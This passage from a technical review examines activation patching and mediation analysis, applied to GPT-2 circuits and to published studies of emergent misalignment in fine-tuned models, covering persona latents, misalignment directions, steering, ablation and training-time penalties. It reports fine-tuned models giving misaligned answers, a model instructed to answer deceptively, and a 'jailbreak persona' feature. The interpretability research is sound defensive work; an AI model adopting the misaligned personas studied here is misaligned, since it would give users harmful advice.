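| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the indirect object task, the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave milk to" with "Mary". In the later-year task, it completes a range of years with a plausible end year. In the last two rows, the direction of patching almost entirely determines which heads rank as most important.

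Some standard tests would miss this problem. Researchers often check patching methods on small transformers compiled from simple programs, so they know in advance how each transformer works. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every mediator.

For a set of components, the theorem adds a term for each group of two or more:

effect of resetting the set = sum of each PIE + sum of each INT + sum of the cross-interactions

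With two components, the cross-interaction is their joint effect minus their two separate NIEs. If it is negative, each component matters less once the other has been reset; if it is positive, each matters more, as when one can compensate for the other. A researcher can't calculate the cross-interaction from any number of single patches.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Earlier work had traced the indirect object task in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all the heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Their outcome was the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

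| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L10H10 | Backup for heads like L9H9 | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L10H7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of any head but only the twelfth-largest NIE. Inserting it helps a great deal when no other head is supplying the name, but resetting it in the intact model has little effect. Resetting L5H5 has a large effect, but inserting it alone does almost nothing, because its signal is useful only if other heads are in the right state to act on it. A researcher who patched in only one direction would overlook one of these two heads.

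The four backup heads that behave most like L9H9 rank 4th to 12th by PIE but 15th to 128th by NIE. Three of the four had about the same effect whether or not the researchers had reset the main name-copying heads, so their negative interactions don't necessarily mean that they take over when those heads fail. Two other backup heads did change after the reset. The NIE of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. Finding out which heads replace one another therefore requires patching them together.

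Larger sets don't always have larger effects. Resetting the 26 circuit heads lowered the outcome by 4.75, but resetting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Resetting the other 118 heads alone lowered it by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52. These other heads help while the circuit works but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit has been reset, so resetting them too recovers 1.08. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain it.

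Two MLP blocks in the later-year task are an example of overlap. Replacing one block's output with its average lowered the outcome by 0.374, and replacing the other's lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions, so single patches understated the blocks' joint importance.

### When the model changes instead of the prompt

Unlike a change of prompt, fine-tuning can change how the later layers respond to a feature, which creates interaction even if everything is linear. Suppose misalignment depends on a feature M as follows:

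- Base model: Y = c₀ + b₀M
- Fine-tuned model: Y = c₁ + b₁M

If fine-tuning shifts the feature by D, resetting it in the fine-tuned model removes b₁D and inserting it in the base model adds b₀D. The interaction is (b₁ − b₀)D. In the four-state table, D is 2 units, b₀ is 2 points per unit and b₁ is 6, so insertion adds 4 points, resetting removes 12 and the interaction is 8. If b₀ were zero, inserting the feature would have no effect, but resetting it would still remove 12 points. A failed insertion is weak evidence against mediation, because fine-tuning may have made the later layers respond to the feature.

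Zhou measured this kind of interaction by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another. The mediator is the whole activation passed between them. The outcome, measured at the first token where the two models disagree, is the logit of the fine-tuned model's next token minus the logit of the base model's. Across five pairs of pre-trained and instruction-tuned models, switching to the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when the early layers came from the base model and 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. The interaction is the difference, 1.68 logits, which is more than twice the effect with the base model's early layers.

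Across seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompts, the interaction ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 logits. OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, had the lowest value. On mathematical prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed its own, so a large learned change can work almost independently of the earlier layers.

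These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two sets of fine-tuned models learned identical answers in four formats, such as JSON. One set learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes. Using codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in one base model and 4.18 in another, and the interaction increased in all six paired training runs. So the interaction for the same behaviour can depend on how the model learned it. These scores are for single tokens, so they don't show how often whole answers would change.

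Attention heads read earlier tokens through stored numbers called keys and values, which together form the KV cache. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through this cache. Loos and Eberle swapped it in both directions between the base and fine-tuned versions of three models on 12 tasks, and graded whole answers. For one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 7.2% of answers were misaligned, against 0.0% for the base model. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned, which is two-thirds of the effect.

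Their results fall into four groups, each with its own kind of interaction:

| Fine-tuned cache in the base model | Base cache in the fine-tuned model | Interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears | Small | Always answering in German |
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour remains | Negative, since either the cache or the weights are enough | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
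| Behaviour doesn't appear | Behaviour disappears | Positive, since it needs both | Misalignment in the Qwen models, with the last prompt token left out |
| Behaviour doesn't appear | Behaviour remains | Small | Extracting records as JSON |

Most behaviours were in the first or last group. Misalignment moved from the third group to the first when the patch included the last token of the prompt, so a feature's share can depend on a single token. The results come mainly from models fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the frozen model. With full fine-tuning or higher learning rates, the fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on their caches.

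The choice of directions matters as much as the choice of tokens. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), inserting a fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain "Fourier planes" raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Inserting its coordinates along a small set of directions where the two models differed most raised accuracy to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions recovered about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. They account for a smaller share of the fine-tuning effect, because the base model already had some of that performance. For example, if 73% accuracy were 92% of the fine-tuned model's, the directions would account for about 85% of the gain.

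Patching activations also doesn't locate the weights that training changed, because a head may pass on a change that began in an earlier layer. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore copies a component's fine-tuned weights, rather than its activations, into the base model. In its study of instruction following, the likely sources of the signal were in early layers, and heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed it. Those heads can be mediators even if their own weights hardly changed.

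### An example with two features

The numbers in this example are invented. A base model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time and the fine-tuned model 40%, so the total effect is 38 points. The researcher patches two features, M₁ and M₂, in every combination:

| Rest of the model | Both features at base values | Only M₁ at its fine-tuned value | Only M₂ at its fine-tuned value | Both at fine-tuned values |
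|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 10% | 22% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned | 6% | 12% | 22% | 40% |

In the fine-tuned model, resetting M₁ lowers misalignment from 40% to 22%, a drop of 18 points. Resetting M₂ removes 28 points, and resetting both removes 34. The separate effects add up to 46, so the cross-interaction is 34 − 46 = −12 points. Resetting M₁ removes only 6 more points once M₂ has been reset, and resetting M₂ removes 16 more once M₁ has been reset.

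In the base model, inserting M₁ adds 8 points, inserting M₂ adds 20 and inserting both adds 32, which is 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction with the rest of the model is 18 − 8 = 10 points for M₁, 28 − 20 = 8 for M₂ and 34 − 32 = 2 for the pair. The direction of patching therefore changes each feature's share but hardly affects the pair's.

| Claim | Do the numbers support it? |
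|---|---|
| Resetting M₁ alone removes 18 of the 38 points. | Yes. |
| The two features together mediate 89% of the effect. | Yes, for resetting. Inserting them gives 84%. |
| M₂ has a larger effect than M₁. | Yes, whatever the state of the other feature and the rest of the model. |
| M₁ mediates 47% of the effect and M₂ another 74%. | No. This counts 12 points twice. |
| M₁ mediates 16% of the effect. | Only if M₂ is already at its base value. |
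| Raising M₁ is enough to produce most of the misalignment. | No. It adds only 8 points to the base model. |

A Shapley division would give M₁ 12 points and M₂ 22, but no single patch removes either amount.

The researcher also needs enough answers to distinguish these interactions from chance. With 1,000 independent answers per cell, the cross-interaction of −12 points in the fine-tuned model has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is clearly not zero. The 4-point interaction in the base model has a standard error of about 2.2 points and could be chance. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, which makes the real uncertainty larger. Loos and Eberle allow for this by resampling whole prompts to calculate their intervals.

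The interactions also depend on the scale. Resetting M₁ in the fine-tuned model lowers the log-odds of misalignment by 0.86 if M₂ is at its fine-tuned value and by 0.76 if M₂ is at its base value. These effects are nearly equal, so most of the 12-point interaction comes from measuring in percentage points. Percentage points are still the right scale for estimating how many bad answers would disappear, but log-odds are more useful for testing whether the model combines the two features in some special way.

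### Steering and ablation

Steering and ablation also set a feature directly, but neither uses the amount by which fine-tuning changed it. In a linear model with slope b:

- Resetting the feature removes b × (fine-tuned value − base value).
- Ablating it, which sets it to zero, removes b × (fine-tuned value).
- Steering it by s units adds b × s.

The next table applies these formulas to three invented features in a fine-tuned model that is misaligned 40% of the time:

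| Feature | Base value | Fine-tuned value | Points per unit | Change from resetting | Change from ablating | Change from steering by +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by fine-tuning | 1 | 3 | 6 | −12 | −18 | +30 |
| Unchanged | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −12 | +15 |
| Suppressed | 2 | 0 | −5 | −10 | 0 | −25 |

All three features respond to steering, but the second mediates none of the fine-tuning effect. Ablation also makes the second feature look important, because it removes something the base model already had. Ablation can't detect the third feature's role, because fine-tuning has already reduced that feature to zero. This limitation matters for emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning can suppress features related to safety.

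Steering is even less informative if the response isn't linear. Suppose a feature causes misalignment only when its reading exceeds 5, and fine-tuning raises it from 1 to 3. Steering it to 8 would produce many bad answers, although the feature contributed nothing to the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Steering by the average shift comes closer to inserting the feature, but it can still mislead if fine-tuning shifts the feature by 20 units on a tenth of prompts and not at all on the rest.

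*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that, in a model whose components add up, patching measures the difference in a component between two runs, while ablation measures its absolute level. Neither effect limits the size of the other. Suppose a model says yes if the sum of two components is positive, and each component is −1 on one prompt and +3 on another. On the first prompt the sum is −2, so the model says no. Patching in either component from the second prompt raises the sum to 2 and changes the answer. Ablating either one raises the sum only to −1, so the answer stays the same. The two methods can therefore disagree even when no component compensates for another. In real models, later components sometimes do compensate, which can make ablation understate a component's importance further.

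Ablation is still useful for checking whether a model uses the features that a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in a Gemma model told to answer factual questions deceptively. Ablating SAE latents that both aligned with the probe and strongly affected the model's output changed up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Ablating equally large sets changed 6% if the latents aligned only with the probe, and 1% if they were random. The random set is a control for the effect of ablating that many latents. The effect peaked at about 96 latents and then declined, because some of the later additions pushed the answers the other way. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show what fine-tuning changed.

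### Activations the model would never produce

A patch can work by creating a state that never occurs in either model. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, H₁ = x, H₂ = 0 and H₃ = x. Its output, 2H₂ + H₃, equals x. The output is not computed from H₁, and H₂ is 0 for every x.

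Suppose the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the base model and (5, 0, 5) in the fine-tuned one, so that the outputs are 1 and 5. A researcher takes the direction that weights H₁ and H₂ equally and resets the fine-tuned model's reading along it to the base value. The readings differ between the models only because H₁ does, but moving along the direction changes H₁ and H₂ by the same amount. The patched values are (3, −2, 5), and the output is 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1. The patch appears to remove the entire fine-tuning effect, although it leaves H₃, which carried the effect, unchanged. The output drops because the patch gives H₂ a value that neither model would produce.

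Makelov and colleagues tested for such illusions by removing the part of a direction that the next weights ignore. If the effect of patching then falls sharply, they suspect an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that this test can also flag a correct direction. In the toy network, H₃ alone is the right direction, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. With the ignored part removed, the same patch gives only 1.8, while the misleading direction gives 2.6 and so looks less suspicious than the correct one. If the researcher rescales the remaining parts to length 1, both directions give 5, so neither version of the test correctly distinguishes them in this network.

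Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion" because they regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They consider the evidence from real models weak. In one GPT-2 experiment, patching the learned directions in MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. Their criticism of the test is convincing, but a mediation claim is about the path that fine-tuning actually used, so a patch that works through H₂ still gives the wrong explanation. Checking whether H₂ ever takes the value −2 in an unpatched run would reveal this problem.

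Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods all produced activations outside the normal range. This can be harmless, for example if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. They also built a small network in which it was harmful. Adding the average difference between two classes to an example of the second class made the network assign it to the first. In one case, the change came entirely from a unit that was inactive on every natural example of either class.

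A patch can also look harmless until the context changes. In a version of the same network with an extra context signal, the patched example switched to a third class when the signal exceeded 0.75, rather than 1 without the patch. Testing only low values would have missed this. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations are from natural ones and testing patches in different contexts.

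Patching one feature at a time produces particularly unnatural activations when features are correlated. Suppose fine-tuning raises two features by 2 units each, and within each model both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The difference between their values has a standard deviation of 0.32. Resetting one feature to its base-model value changes that difference by 2 units, or more than six standard deviations. If the features were uncorrelated, the same change would be only 1.4 standard deviations. Resetting both restores a pair of values that the base model had on that prompt, so the joint result is often more trustworthy than either single result.

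Even a joint patch leaves the rest of the activation in its fine-tuned state, and the model may not work properly with the combination. Loos and Eberle took models fine-tuned to convert sentences into structured commands and gave them the base model's cache throughout, and 17% to 41% of the answers collapsed into repetitive loops. In such a case, the trained behaviour drops partly because the patch has broken the model. Researchers should therefore grade patched answers for coherence as well as misalignment, and compare the results with those from moving the activation by the same amount in a random direction.

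## Judging published claims about fine-tuned models

The most direct way to check a claim that one feature carries a fine-tuning effect would be to take readings from the base and fine-tuned models, fit single-mediator and joint regressions to the same readings, and compare the feature's share of the effect in each. Non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no study that does this. Published claims about emergent misalignment rest instead on interventions, most of which change one feature at a time.

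*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) is one of two papers that come close to analysing a fine-tuning effect through internal features. Its mediators are instead visible in the text, as the ways a reasoning model switches between languages. A regression on 80,532 pieces of reasoning predicts accuracy from the fine-tuning task and the whole set of switching behaviours. The direct effect is the predicted change in accuracy if fine-tuning had left those behaviours as they were in the base model. Fine-tuning on translation into English had a positive indirect effect. The paper gives only the behaviours' joint effect, because estimating one behaviour's effect alone would mean considering impossible outcomes, which is Woodward's independent fixability problem.

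*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) compares one internal direction with sets of up to four, but its treatment is a change of prompt that raises or lowers the authority of a source. The experiment copied readings from each prompt's run into the other's and averaged the effects. On facts about the colours of 24 new subjects, two directions produced 83% of the effect of four. However, the two-direction effect fell below the 95th percentile of one family of control subspaces, so more than one in twenty of those controls did at least as well. Adding directions can increase a set's apparent share even if the set has no special connection to the concept, so a joint share needs to be compared with that of a control set of the same size.

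### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards each of their ten final latents, and steered its misaligned fine-tuned versions away from them. The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. Increasing its activation made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. How much the activation rose during fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on bad advice raises the latent's activation and that the models' answers are sensitive to it.

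"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" measures the effect of the toxic persona latent without holding the other nine latents fixed. To check that the ten aren't copies of one concept, the paper compares their directions, which are much more similar to each other than random pairs are, but not equivalent. Because the directions overlap, some of the effect credited to the toxic persona could belong to the sarcasm latents.

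More detailed results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that several features are involved. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to have more active sarcasm latents, and models trained on subtly wrong advice had a more active "understatement" latent. When they scored each fine-tuned model on several kinds of misbehaviour, no model's profile matched the one that any single latent produced.

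The latent also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent is therefore promising as an early warning, which is the use Wang and colleagues propose. For a mediation analysis, these results mean that each unit of activation doesn't add a fixed number of points to the misalignment score. Either the latent has an effect only above some threshold, or its effect depends on something else that fine-tuning changes only when more of the data is bad. Steering one latent at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

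So the experiments support the claim that this latent can control misalignment in GPT-4o, and that fine-tuning moves it in the direction that would cause misalignment. They don't show what share of the misalignment would disappear if the latent went back to its base value.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing later found that a different latent ranked highest by attribution in their model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They called this latent "provocative", and it is most active on heated political writing. Steering a well-behaved model with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points, more than any other latent on either of their lists of 100. The same latent ranked first in a second case study, of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Steering with it in that case raised the unwanted endorsements by 40 points.

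Which latent looks most important therefore depends on the model and on how the researchers drew up the list. The result also weakens the idea that a latent that strongly steers a behaviour must represent that behaviour, since one latent produced two quite different behaviours. Neither study held the persona latent fixed while changing the provocative one, or the reverse.

### Assistant features that fall

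The original ranking included only latents that rose. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupre la Tour examined the 1,000 latents that fell the most. He steered the misaligned models towards each one, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation.

Steering with several of these latents restored good behaviour. The most effective one had also fallen furthest. It responds to clear explanatory writing, and in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so Dupre la Tour called it the "assistant persona" latent. Steering with it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. Incoherence also stayed below 1%, whereas every other latent that restored good behaviour made answers less coherent.

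Many of the latents that best restored alignment produced only limited misalignment when pushed down in the original model. OpenAI concludes in its follow-up that misaligned personas drive bad behaviour and that assistant features protect against it.

In patching terms, this looks like a positive interaction, where losing the assistant feature matters mainly when something else, such as a raised persona feature, is already pushing towards bad answers. That is plausible, but the asymmetry could instead come from the intervention. The steering strength was the same for every latent, regardless of how far fine-tuning had moved it, and pushing a latent's direction far below its normal range may have no clear meaning for the model.

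The finding matters for the toxic persona claim because the original tests let the assistant latents vary freely. If lowering one latent removes most of the misalignment and raising another removes nearly all of it, the two effects can't be separate shares of the total. The missing experiment is small and would test the fine-tuned model under three conditions: with the persona latent reset to its base value, with the assistant latent reset, and with both reset.

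Vetter and colleagues found the same two kinds of feature in four open-weight models. Suppressing features that had risen or restoring features that had fallen could substantially reduce misalignment. Steering can also overshoot the effect of fine-tuning. Steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made an aligned Gemma 3 model misaligned 62% of the time, while fine-tuning itself produced misalignment at most 35% of the time. Treating the ratio of these rates as a proportion mediated would give 177%.

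The random control is reassuring because fifty randomly chosen features from the same shortlist of shifted features almost never caused coherent misalignment in any of the three models tested. But the size of a feature's shift did not predict its steering effect, and the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across the three kinds of training data.

### One direction and a nearly perpendicular adapter

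The best evidence for a single direction comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025), in a post on the Alignment Forum. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice and built a difference-of-means direction from the model's misaligned and aligned answers. One version of the model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Ablating a single such direction lowered the rate to 1%, and ablating each layer's own direction lowered it to zero.

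Soligo and colleagues also ablated the medical model's direction in another model, which was fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports and had not been used to find the direction. Misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two models also differed in their adapters, with 9 small ones in one model and 336 larger ones in the other, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

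The simplest of the trained models had one rank-1 adapter, which computes a single number s from the activations and adds s times a fixed vector B. The adapter made the model broadly misaligned, yet B had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer.

Soligo and colleagues then ran two tests at layer 24, where the adapter was. Removing the misalignment direction from B lowered misalignment by 30%. Ablating the same direction from the model's activations at that layer lowered it by 76%.

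The difference makes sense once we work out what each test changes. Let v be the misalignment direction, with length 1. Everything before the adapter is the same as in the base model, so on the same text:

h_F = h_B + sB

The fine-tuned reading along v exceeds the base reading by s(v·B). Removing v from B subtracts exactly that amount, so the first test is a full patch that resets the reading to its base value. By this test, the direction accounts for about 30% of the fine-tuning effect at layer 24. The second test is an ablation, so it also removes whatever the base model already had along v and can give a much larger estimate.

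Even 30% is surprisingly high, since the part of B along v is only 4% of B's length. The answers may be very sensitive to this part, or the model may be close to a threshold where any small weakening of B has a large effect. Removing an equally small part of B in a random direction would help distinguish these explanations.

The other 70% must leave layer 24 through some other part of B, but it could still reach the misalignment direction later. Soligo and colleagues steered with B and v separately, and the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, far above the level for random vectors. Ablating v at all layers, not just layer 24, lowered misalignment by 98%. A single direction could therefore be a bottleneck late in the model while carrying only a minority of the effect where the adapter acts.

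The experiments did not hold any rival direction fixed. Directions for narrower kinds of misalignment, such as sexism or bad financial advice, had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general one. By the squared-cosine rule, ablating the general direction would undo 42% to 90% of a shift along any of these narrower directions. The results support the claim that misbehavior in several fine-tuned models depends on something along the general direction, but not the claim that fine-tuning changed only one feature.

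### Blocking features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu intervened earlier, using the 20 latents from their selection procedure. During fine-tuning they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = training loss + λ × (squared movement of the chosen latents beyond their base values)

The penalty applies only to movement in the direction associated with misalignment, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. With λ = 0, 40% of answers to the held-out prompts were misaligned after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the highest setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the penalised one worked better, lowering misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

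The same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of training data. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six target domains, and incoherence rose by 2.7 points. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data, with a loss of about 4% on that task. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 95%, and it reports reductions of 95% to 98% for its best variant, which penalised 42 latents.

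These percentages compare two training runs, so they aren't proportions mediated. Blocking a latent during training changes what the rest of the model learns, whereas resetting it in a finished model leaves the other changes from fine-tuning in place.

The controls support a joint role for the latents. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect. Penalising only the latents that fine-tuning raises, or only those it lowers, worked less well than penalising both, which fits the findings about assistant features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also varied the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20 and saw a sharp improvement at about 13. The three latents added between 10 and 13 did little when penalised alone. Fine-tuning can apparently work around the penalty when it covers only a few latents, so testing latents one at a time would understate their joint effect.

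The misalignment came back with longer training, and after two epochs at λ = 3,000 the model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked latents had not risen again. If they also stayed near their base values on the test prompts, their movement mediated almost none of this misalignment. They may not have stayed there, because the penalty covers only the answers in the training data.

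Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

1. **The latents had changed meaning.** The SAE's continued good reconstruction is mild evidence against this.
2. **Later layers had learned to work around the block.** Misalignment returned even when they froze every layer above the penalised one, so changes in those layers aren't necessary.
3. **Other features at the same layer had taken over.** This best fits their patching result, in which restoring the whole layer during the answer eliminated the misalignment.

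They then repeated their search on the relapsed model and found 20 promising latents. These had an average steering score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. Training with a combined set of 100 latents from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower over the same number of epochs.

The experiment is good evidence both that the original latents are a major route to misalignment in ordinary, short fine-tuning and that other routes are possible. An estimate of one latent's share that is correct for one fine-tuned model may therefore be wrong for a model trained longer or under a constraint.

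### One shared persona or several

The 2025 results left open whether different kinds of bad training data act through the same features. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) makes the strongest case that they do, having looked for the features before any fine-tuning.

Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Only the system prompt differed, so any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Each of four subject areas yielded a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

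Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning completely prevented broad misalignment. Adding it to the original model caused up to 45.4% misalignment, with at least 98% of answers coherent, while a random vector of the same length caused none.

This study also tested another explanation. The persona subspace overlapped with a direction for the ordinary assistant character, at an average cosine of 0.565, so removing the subspace might have worked by disturbing that character. Nadaf removed the assistant direction from the subspace and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was still 0.0%. The part shared with the assistant direction is therefore not needed for the result. This is a weaker control than holding the assistant feature at its base value, because later layers and further training could still change that feature.

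Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, make the best case for several misalignment directions. They built one from each of four kinds of training data in Qwen2.5-32B models: insecure code, and bad medical, financial and sports advice. They compared the directions using whitened cosines, which are computed after rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction.

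The code and medical directions had a whitened cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Measurement noise can't explain such low values, because directions from separate training runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Ablating the medical model's own direction roughly halved its misalignment, but ablating the code model's direction did not remove it. Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as a partly shared subspace in which each kind of training data uses a largely distinct direction.

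Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The financial and sports directions had an ordinary cosine of 0.57 but a whitened cosine of 0.04. Ablation works in the ordinary space, so removing one of these directions would undo 0.57² = 32% of a shift along the other. So a direction can reduce misalignment in another model even if the two models' directions look nearly unrelated after whitening. The successful transfer from the medical to the sports model does not prove that both models use one feature.

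Measurement doesn't fully explain the different results, though. The medical direction worked in a sports model with 14 billion parameters, while the code direction failed in a medical model with 32 billion. The studies also used different training methods, and Drake and Eberstadt found that the method matters. When they trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code using low-rank LoRA, it moved towards the persona direction and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning on the same data moved it slightly away from that direction, and 0.3% of its answers were misaligned.

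A third study, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examines attention heads in three fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each version, it identifies the five heads that most moved the base model's activations towards a misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in every version. The paper's main experiment reset all five heads together to the outputs the base model would have produced on the same text.

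| Intervention | Misalignment before | Misalignment after | With a random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: subspace removed during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: medical model's own direction removed after training | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*: five heads reset, medical model | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| The same, financial model | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
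| The same, sports model | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates aren't comparable between studies because the studies used different prompts and judges. Only the head experiment uses base-model values, so it comes closest to measuring an indirect effect. If the base model gives no misaligned answers to these prompts, the five heads together mediate about 41% of the effect in the medical model, 75% in the financial one and 73% in the sports one. These shares can't be divided among the heads. They are also based on only nine prompts, and the 95% interval for the medical model's 16-point drop runs from about 6 to 27 points.

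The findings support a shared region of activation space more than a single shared feature. The shared part is large enough for one intervention to help in several models, but different kinds of training data also act through separate paths.

### Null and uncertain results

Nadaf also removed the subspace from a model that had already become misaligned. This lowered misalignment by only 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%), whereas removing the subspace during training prevented misalignment completely. The subspace may be essential for learning the behaviour but less important once the model has learned it, or ablation after training may be a weaker intervention. This ablation also sets the readings to zero, like the others, so 36% is not quite the mediated share either.

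Completely preventing broad misalignment also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. Part of this drop is automatic, because the same alignment scale measures both outcomes. Still, the experiment can't show that the subspace carries broad misalignment rather than the ability to play any bad adviser. The latents that Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked seem more specific to broad misalignment, since their models kept most of the narrow behaviour.

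In a separate experiment, Nadaf tested selectivity directly by trying to remove the model's standing tendency to misbehave without removing its ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf estimated a component for each, removed the second component from the first, and edited the remainder out of the model's weights. If the tendency and the ability were separable, this edit should have reduced misalignment much more than the ability to portray bad characters.

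The edit did not reduce the misalignment more than it reduced the ability. The selectivity score, a standardised difference between the two falls, was −0.23 (p = 0.43), with the negative sign meaning that the ability fell more. The confidence interval included zero, and the test was too weak to rule out a modest difference in either direction. The edit may also have been in the wrong place, since in a related test the persona component made up just 0.3% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. The result gives no support for selective removal but doesn't rule it out.

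Other results conflict. Removing the persona subspace during training prevented misalignment, but when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. It rose in all three training runs, and steering in random directions never raised it above the unsteered rate. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the constant push by recruiting the persona more strongly. Removing the subspace creates no such push to compensate for, which might explain why the two interventions had opposite effects, though the models and training methods also differed.

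The placebo, which presents the same insecure code as teaching material, is also a problem. It is supposed to produce less misalignment than the insecure-code dataset, but it did not in Nadaf's own fine-tuned models. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. The first training step did separate the two datasets in the expected direction on a smoother measure, based on the probabilities of fixed answers. A feature could therefore appear to mediate the expected difference on that measure even though there is no such difference in the rate of misaligned answers.

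### Subliminal learning as a comparison

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher told to love cats writes lists of numbers. Researchers filter out any references to cats, then fine-tune a copy of the original model on the numbers. This copy, the student, starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

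Subliminal learning is a promising case for a single mediator, because the new behaviour is narrow and the training data contain no obvious trace of it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that one vector explains most of the effect. They calculated a teacher vector, the average change in activations that the cat prompt produces, and a student vector, the average change that fine-tuning produces. During training, the student vector became closely aligned with the teacher vector.

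The paper's main test is better suited to measuring mediation than most tests in work on emergent misalignment. It replaced the student's reading along the student vector with the original model's reading on the same text, rather than setting the student's reading to zero. This removed more than half of the trait. Adding the student vector to the original model also produced the trait without any fine-tuning. Ablating the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

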